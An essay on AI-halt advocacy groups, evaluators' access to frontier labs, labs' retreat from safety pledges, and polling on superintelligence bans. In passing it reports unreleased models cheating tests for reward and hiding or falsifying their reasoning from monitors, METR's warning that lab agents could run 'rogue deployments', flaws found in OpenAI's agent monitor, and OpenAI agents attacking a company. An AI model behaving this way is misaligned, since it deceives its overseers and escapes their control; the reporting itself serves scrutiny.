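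Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) gives a reason even well-connected groups appeal to the public. Kollman interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and other people active in Washington, and compared the groups' tactics with opinion polls. He concluded that leaders do this to show politicians how much voters care about an issue, and sometimes to make more voters care. Friendly officials may need that proof as much as hostile ones do. The MEP who agreed with PauseAI, for example, asked for more public support. The tactic also works best once an issue is popular, which fits the timing of the halt campaigns in 2023.

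Public support may also be the most valuable thing a citizen group can offer. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* describes research on 56 European policy issues, based on 185 interviews and 818 media articles. Citizen groups had more influence than businesses over which issues officials took up, because they could credibly tell officials what the public wanted. Businesses mostly offered technical expertise. Halt groups will rarely know more than the labs about unreleased models, but they can find out what voters think of them. Passing a law takes much more than getting an issue onto the agenda, especially if an industry opposes the law.

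### Who has access to the labs and what they ask for

METR probably has more formal access to frontier labs than any campaigner. It has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it free access to models. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive their developers and has examined some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Neither organisation campaigns for a halt. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead asks the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from AI that developers use internally.

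Lab staff have more access than any evaluator, and some of them want a halt. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others said the companies should stop training new models entirely.

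They were alarmed by what the unreleased models did in internal tests. Labs train models by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models had become better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

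Several employees also told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and staff who understood the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. The article shows that some people with the best possible access want a halt, but not what share of staff would support one, because the sources were anonymous and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

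Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for forecasting AI development. Although he has worked inside a frontier lab, the group's 2026 "Plan A" calls for governments to set international limits.

Not every critic outside the labs supports a halt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have no special access to the labs and oppose drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did. They think limiting who may build it would concentrate power and leave society more fragile, and they would rather make institutions better at handling accidents and misuse.

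| Organisation or people | Access to frontier labs | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Unreleased models, internal data and interviews | Regular outside assessments |
| Apollo Research | Some models before release | No campaign for a halt |
| Staff in the Axios report | Daily work with unreleased models | Divided; some want training to stop |
| AI Futures Project | Led by a former OpenAI researcher | International limits |
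| FLI | Personal contact with lab leaders | A conditional ban on superintelligence |
| MIRI | Long-standing contact with researchers | An international halt |
| ControlAI | Staff from a smaller AI company | A ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Almost none | A worldwide pause on frontier AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No special access | Resilience instead of a halt |

Lab access does not determine what an organisation asks for, since the table includes people with access who want a halt and people without access who do not. There may still be a weaker relationship. METR and Apollo have formal agreements that let them examine unreleased models, and neither campaigns for a halt. None of the four halt groups is known to have such an agreement.

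That pattern is weak evidence because it rests on only six organisations. If the labs had given formal access to two of the six at random, they would have picked METR and Apollo about 7 per cent of the time, since there are 15 possible pairs. This would be mildly interesting if the six were a random sample, but they are in the table because they are well known as evaluators or halt campaigners. Evaluators need access to do their work and campaigners do not, so the type of work could explain both who has access and what each organisation asks for. The pattern also depends on counting only formal access. If private conversations with lab leaders count, FLI has access too and the pattern no longer holds.

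The table also omits any group that wanted a halt but failed to raise money and closed, and any employee who quietly supports a halt. The Danish study started with a list of nearly all the active national groups, but nobody has a comparable list for AI.

### What METR's access bought and what it cost

METR's recent work at Anthropic is a good test of how much an evaluator can achieve with unusually deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on staffing, computing power, test scores and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

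METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It based this partly on an index that combines scores on many tests, where Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

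Access also let METR compare what Anthropic said in public and in private, which an outside campaigner could not have done. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

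Faster research can trigger a warning in Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information from its report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had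 several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether it chose the right one.

Many people will see only the headline figure. AP (2026), for example, summed up the assessment by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is roughly what METR concluded, but it leaves out the limit to well-specified tasks and the wide range of uncertainty.

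Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Halt campaigners would find that reason hard to dismiss, because their own argument about the AI race implies that helping rivals catch up is dangerous. Yudkowsky's 2017 list of requirements for an adequate project included strict secrecy about research. Information that informs the public might also accelerate the race, which is a problem for anyone who wants voters to judge how close the danger is.

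The redactions had an obvious justification, but another of Anthropic's decisions is harder to assess. According to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. It did so halfway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division. The check would have provided useful evidence of how seriously Anthropic took safety, but Anthropic controlled METR's access and so could cancel it.

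METR has also had some effect on what labs do. It and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. So access can bring a little insider leverage, at least over repairs that a lab has its own reasons to make. That is still far from making a company stop, which ControlAI objected that METR could not do.

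### Whether labs give access to those who ask for less

The evaluators might ask for less than a halt because working with the labs persuaded them that less was needed. Or the labs might give access to organisations whose requests they already find acceptable. It may also be that people who think better measurement will help become evaluators, while people who think it won't help join campaigns.

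Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which means, among other things, that evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Neither criterion would exclude a supporter of a halt. However, the expertise is easiest to acquire by working with models that the labs supply, and someone who thinks the labs should close is less likely to spend years doing that.

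Anthropic does not seem to require favourable reviews in return for access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that a survey of staff who used the models had a small sample and questions that were too coarse. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR more access than before, similar to an employee's. But METR had not asked Anthropic to stop training models, and there is no well-known case of a halt group applying for similar access and being refused. It is still untested whether a lab would give such access to an organisation that was also campaigning to shut down the lab's main business.

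Even if the labs don't select for mild demands, an evaluator has reasons to be careful about what it says. METR acknowledged this in its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and information about how they used them. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices, but that it stood by its conclusions.

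One reader of that report commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably right in the spring. By October, Anthropic had signed an agreement at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, so it needed somebody to evaluate it, but it could still choose whom. It was working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to others.

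METR also noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. These disclosures make METR easier to trust, but they also show pressures that a less careful evaluator might not disclose.

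Earlier agreements gave the labs more control. In September, for instance, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days to test the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

These pressures affect METR's wording more than its demand. If METR had once wanted a halt and softened as it gained access, that would be stronger evidence of reverse causation, but it had access almost from the start. METR began as a project at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and it tested GPT-4 before the model's release. It always planned for its research to help others manage the risk. METR (2025) said that each part of its work would feed into companies' risk management and governments' tracking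 of risks. People with that plan would seek access and ask for better assessments even if no lab pressured them.

It is also hard to know what evaluators think in private. METR (2026) explained in February that its confidentiality policy has six levels and covers its policy work and relationships with labs as well as unreleased models. The policy has practical reasons, since a leak could end METR's access. But an organisation that does not publicly call for a halt might still have staff who want one. The employees who told Axios that training should stop are an extreme case, because they held that view while working at a lab but would not attach their names to it.

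### Alfour's claim that ties to the labs discourage plain warnings

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, thinks such ties have distorted the whole field of AI safety. In an essay from early 2026, he argues that most politicians and voters have never heard that superintelligence could cause extinction. In his experience, people are easy to persuade once they hear about it, and the hard parts are getting their attention, informing them and finding something useful for each of them to do. He therefore asks why so many people who believe in the danger have spent the past decade doing something else.

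Alfour's answer is "the Spectre", by which he means a mixture of fear, excessive cleverness, enthusiasm for building AGI and the self-interest of people with connections to AI companies, not a person or a conspiracy. He argues that together these keep producing respectable alternatives to a plain warning. An investor who worries about extinction can put money into Anthropic. A programmer can join a lab's safety team or an evaluator, and a policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to politicians. Philanthropists can fund any of them. Each choice is defensible by itself, but Alfour finds it suspicious that none involves telling the public about the risk.

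He says these alternatives have cost ControlAI money, because donors kept asking why they should not fund a less awkward project. They also let people avoid upsetting friends in a community that overlaps with the labs. As evidence that plain warnings work, he cites the British lawmakers who backed ControlAI's campaign after experts had advised the group to avoid the subject.

If Alfour is right, an organisation with closer ties to the labs should speak less plainly about the danger, even when its staff are just as worried. METR's admission that it omitted some unflattering claims gives this limited support. But in the same report, METR said that AI agents inside the labs plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It expected these to become harder to stop within months. METR did not use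 the word "extinction" in that conclusion, but it still gave a plain warning.

Readers of the essay objected most to what it implied about motives. One thought Alfour was treating everyone at an evaluator, a government AI institute or a cautious think tank as morally corrupt. To justify that, the reader said, Alfour would have to show that ControlAI's method clearly worked better than theirs, and some lawmakers' support for its campaign did not show this. The same reader found that a speech on superintelligence by one of those lawmakers, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an evaluator that Alfour considers a distraction.

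Another reader argued more broadly that if researchers had never tried to make AI safe, the labs could tell politicians that there was still plenty to try. The reader said campaigners can now point to years of attempts and show how they failed. This seems right, and MIRI is probably the best example, since its failed research is part of what makes its warnings credible. The argument supports having some researchers, but it does not show that the field has the right balance between research and public warnings.

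Other explanations for the silence have little to do with the labs. One reader suggested that people enjoy research more than politics and then tell themselves that research is the best way to prevent extinction. Another found the arguments for extinction risk fairly convincing but worried about being wrong, because so many people thought the idea absurd. That reader also disliked the control over hardware, software and perhaps private life that a halt might require.

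The need for funding kept ControlAI from concentrating on superintelligence at first, even though nobody at a frontier lab had influence over it. The same, simpler explanation could apply to other groups that Alfour accuses of avoiding the subject. One critic accused ControlAI of running its early campaign on deepfakes in bad faith, as a way to slow AI down. Like Alfour's accusation, this was an unproven claim about motives. Alfour denied that the campaign had been misleading.

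In his replies, Alfour based some of his case on honesty instead of effectiveness, arguing that people who believe in extinction risk and work in AI policy ought to make that belief abundantly clear, whether or not it helps them. That argument doesn't depend on why they have kept quiet, so it avoids the weakest part of his essay. Campaigners can meet this standard at little risk, but a lab employee who thinks training should stop could lose their job by saying so openly, along with any chance of influencing the next model from inside.

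## Whether labs have kept their promises and insiders have changed their course

Lab employees who keep quiet to protect their influence assume that the lab will keep its promises and that insiders can change its course. Labs have now made enough promises for outsiders to check whether they keep them. If a company breaks one, it may never have meant to keep it, which would justify distrust of its motives. Or competition from rivals may have made the promise too hard to keep, which would fit the race argument.

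Competition is a more plausible excuse for breaking a promise when keeping it would put a lab far behind its rivals. It is a good excuse for not pausing a training run for a year, but a poor one for not publishing a safety report. If competition is all that stops a company from keeping its promises, the company should also welcome a law that binds its rivals and itself.

### How the labs score

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as protecting models from theft and testing them for dangerous abilities. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers independently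 scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple only four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven companies scored zero on this, and the average was about 17 per cent. (One passage gives 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if eleven scored zero and none scored above 67.)

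A company may have scored zero on a commitment because it didn't disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Some points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produced either. More importantly for the halt groups, none of the commitments required a company to stop or slow down. OpenAI's high score shows that it documented most of the less demanding steps it had promised.

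The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), covers harder questions. FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best against an absolute standard, and FLI averaged their grades. The table shows the results for the companies that also signed the White House commitments.

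| Company | White House indicators met | FLI overall grade | FLI grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |

FLI is a party to this dispute. It chose the indicators, the evidence and the experts, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's own call to prohibit superintelligence. One of the experts, Stuart Russell, had signed that call, and another, David Krueger, later signed a public statement against Anthropic. The low grades therefore deserve more suspicion than the ranking, because an expert who wanted a halt would have no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. FLI also admits it could not check the companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were true.

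The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. They also thought none of the companies had a credible plan for controlling much more capable AI. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". But a company can lack a plan without being dishonest, so the grades for existential safety give more reason to doubt the companies' plans than to distrust their motives.

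### Google DeepMind's late safety report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, report those risks publicly, and explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in the testing. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, without publishing any safety results. According to TIME, Google published a document with a brief section on safety 22 days later and detailed results on 28 April. Google mentioned outside testers in the April update but did not name them.

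On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter of complaint from about 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. (PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.) The signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers.

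Google's head of product for Gemini had said in April that the model was an "experimental" release and so did not yet need a report. But days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. In August a spokesperson said that Google was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had checked the model. But Google told TIME that the institute had received it only after the release.

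PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks first, and the letter of its promise to explain how governments were involved. That distinction is fair. Google says it tested the model before releasing it, so the complaint about risk assessment is mainly about late publication. As for government involvement, Google avoided reporters' direct questions in April and gave a proper answer only in August.

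Competition explains why Google was in a hurry, and other companies also published late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and by the end of August xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, released in July. But if Google had already done the tests, publishing the results would have taken very little effort, so it is hard to blame rivals for the delay. Nothing in the episode suggests that Google was hiding a dangerous result, and it seems more likely that the company was indifferent to a promise nobody could enforce.

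Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, and that other companies also appeared to have broken their promises. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and asked for regulation. His argument is against relying on any company's word, so it does not depend on Google being worse than the others.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

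Anthropic withdrew a much more demanding promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company replaced this commitment with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other contains stricter measures that the company recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

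Anthropic gives much the same explanation as Kaplan, that a careful lab gains little by pausing while careless ones carry on. The company calls this a collective action problem. It admitted that the situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic decides that it no longer has a significant lead.
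- **All its competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every developer of such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their standard.

The halt groups expect a close race in which at least one rival is careless, and neither promise covers that case. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either promise applies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that openly dropping a promise was more honest than quietly breaking it later, and especially preferable to changing the policy just before a release. Anthropic had come close to that in May 2025 when, eight days before releasing its first model under its security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. By the end of May 2026, less than three years after publishing the policy, Anthropic had revised it seven times.

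The February change looks mostly like a response to competition. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In the policy, Anthropic says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. The halt groups want something stricter, but they agree with Anthropic that the rules have to cover everyone.

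The advocacy groups still have a reasonable complaint. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and its promise to pause helped it present itself as the careful lab when keeping the promise required no sacrifice. It withdrew the promise once it expected to have to choose between pausing and keeping up. Even if Amodei was sincere in 2023, a government could not safely rely on a promise that the company can withdraw whenever keeping it becomes difficult.

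### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI's treatment of its critics is harder to explain by the AI race. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. While defending the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas demanding documents to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including FLI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home to deliver one. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill that Encode supported.

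Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owned a competing AI company. Encode denied that Musk funded it. OpenAI had some reason to ask about FLI, since Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI didn't need messages about a state bill to find out about Musk's funding. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

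The subpoenas are a stronger reason to distrust the labs than the other episodes. A treaty that stopped every lab at once would have removed any excuse for rushing a model, but it would not have given OpenAI a reason to demand its critics' private messages. But OpenAI sent the subpoenas two years after FLI and the other groups had begun their public campaigns, and the late Gemini report and Anthropic's new policy also came after 2023. All three may have strengthened the groups' distrust, but they can't have caused the original decision to campaign publicly.

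### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They include leaders of all four halt groups: Soares of MIRI, Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI, Miotti of ControlAI, and Fournes and Meindertsma of PauseAI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US also signed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, and that Anthropic had raised over $81 billion from its share sale.

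Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning everyone else about it, that it dropped its promises to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The charge about pausing is true, because the change is in Anthropic's published policy.

Amodei had defended the company's strategy a month earlier, in an exchange with Calvin summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Calvin, angry that Anthropic had secretly circulated draft legislation to US lawmakers, asked why anyone should trust the company. Amodei replied that its strategy had always been a "race to the top". This is a fair answer to the accusation that Anthropic hides its ambition, but it doesn't explain why the draft was secret.

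Anthropic's record on lobbying is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to soften SB 1047, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, so it probably doesn't oppose all rules, but it clearly wants a say in how strict they are.

FLI's leaders signed a statement against Anthropic, the lab that their own Index ranks first, although xAI would be a more obvious target if they were judging labs by their records. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signatories are challenging the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. Anthropic is also the best example of the idea that a careful lab can make the race safer, which is the main alternative to a halt. Discrediting the company therefore helps the case for a treaty even if its rivals are worse.

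The statement is good evidence that the groups' leaders distrust Anthropic, but not that this distrust explains their strategy. It contains no call for a pause, a law or a treaty. Its signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so distrust of Anthropic evidently doesn't always lead people to want a halt.

### What a seat on OpenAI's board achieved

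ControlAI cites Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board as an example of a failed inside strategy. The seat came with more formal power than any halt group has had over a lab. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky held the seat until 2021. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive.

In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether he prevented something worse. His presence did not stop OpenAI from becoming one of the main competitors in the AI race.

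Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave. Many staff were hoping at the time to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and two of the other three directors left the board.

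Yudkowsky later predicted that something similar would happen if Hassabis tried to close DeepMind. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to change its leadership, but they could not stop the staff and Microsoft from continuing the same work elsewhere. Leverage over a lab therefore depends on employees and investors as well as on whoever is formally in charge.

However, the crisis was a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. The directors gave the staff no specific example of misconduct. A law firm hired by the new board later concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Toner said afterwards that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had shown clear evidence of danger, many of the staff might have supported the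 decision to fire Altman.

### Whether a more careful lab improved its rivals

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own lab, and the best evidence for their approach is that other companies copied some of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is probably the largest change that people inside the labs can claim, and it is what one would expect from a "race to the top".

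But rivals can copy a weaker policy too. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel thought that Anthropic's retreat in 2026 had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The dates do not entirely support this, because OpenAI had already given itself permission in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. When every company ties its safety measures to its competitors', one careless company can give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

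Anthropic has also kept a promise at a cost to its business. The Index describes how the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because it would not accept use in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the view that its principles are only marketing.

Later, reporters asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's AI in an attack that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the system had been used, but that its use had not broken the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. If the head of a lab cannot find out how a customer has used its model, his good intentions offer limited protection.

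### What staff won by objecting or leaving

Employees have changed company policy several times. In 2018 thousands of Google staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also moved away from earlier bans on military work.

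In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week in May 2024. Leike said his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team.

The other dispute was over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. After journalists reported on the agreements, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. OpenAI lost almost nothing by giving up the clause, and keeping it would have been embarrassing. By contrast, the company also needed the computing power for its products.

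*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical account of Anthropic's governance, says that Anthropic had used similar concealed clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises that no such clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Public criticism of OpenAI seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour.

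No staff campaign is known to have made a frontier lab give up its next model. The July 2026 letter by frontier lab employees did not ask for that, and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* notes that Amodei and Kaplan were among those who signed. Employees and executives agreed that they needed outside help, so staff were not trying to overrule their bosses.

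*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that Anthropic's leaders understood the stakes and were "locked in a race", believing that nobody else would act responsibly. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that competition, rather than bad faith, explains the company's conduct, because Coxon knew the company and, having just condemned it, had little reason to excuse it.

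Coxon's announcement spread widely. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days, which grew when the heads of several labs called for a slowdown. Coxon may not have caused those calls, since OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company and Amodei had his own reasons for alarm. According to Axios, many employees who share Coxon's fears have stayed at their labs. Some may be achieving things outsiders cannot see, but Coxon's visible influence came from leaving the lab and speaking to the public.

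## What polls, lawmakers and protests show about public pressure

When Coxon appealed to the public in September 2026, most Americans already supported slowing AI down. The halt groups still have to turn that support into pressure on politicians, and then into law. If they can, they have a good reason to campaign in public, whatever they think of the labs. But all four groups chose this approach in 2023, so results from 2025 and 2026 can show whether the choice was good but not why they made it.

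### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, a survey of 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI, its term for superintelligence. Sixty-four per cent said that companies should never develop it or should wait for proof that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible, a position FLI treats as support for the status quo.

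*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, qualifies both figures. The 64 per cent includes the 30 per cent of respondents who said "never", so about 34 per cent would accept superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe. And 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it either through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Developing it through normal business processes sounds a lot like the status quo, so FLI's 5 per cent probably understates support for the status quo.

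Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against building it. Their answers therefore show what people think after a short introduction, which most voters have not had. That is still useful to a group that wants to inform everyone. Respondents could also support several policies at once, even conflicting ones. In a separate question, 64 per cent backed an immediate pause and 73 per cent backed slow, heavily regulated development. Heavy regulation was the most popular option among people who work in AI, but 52 per cent of them supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

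The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely US voters had to choose between policies. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or only once safe and controllable |
| Gallup, 2025 | Should there be rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slow development? | 80% yes |
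| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |

The ban in the last two questions would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants. Voters much preferred the ban to having no rules, but most preferred safety standards to the ban. A government could therefore satisfy most of them with far less than a halt. ControlAI and FLI make a narrower demand, about superintelligence alone, which is closer to the statement that 82 per cent accepted. But people could only agree or disagree with that statement and weren't offered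 a milder policy.

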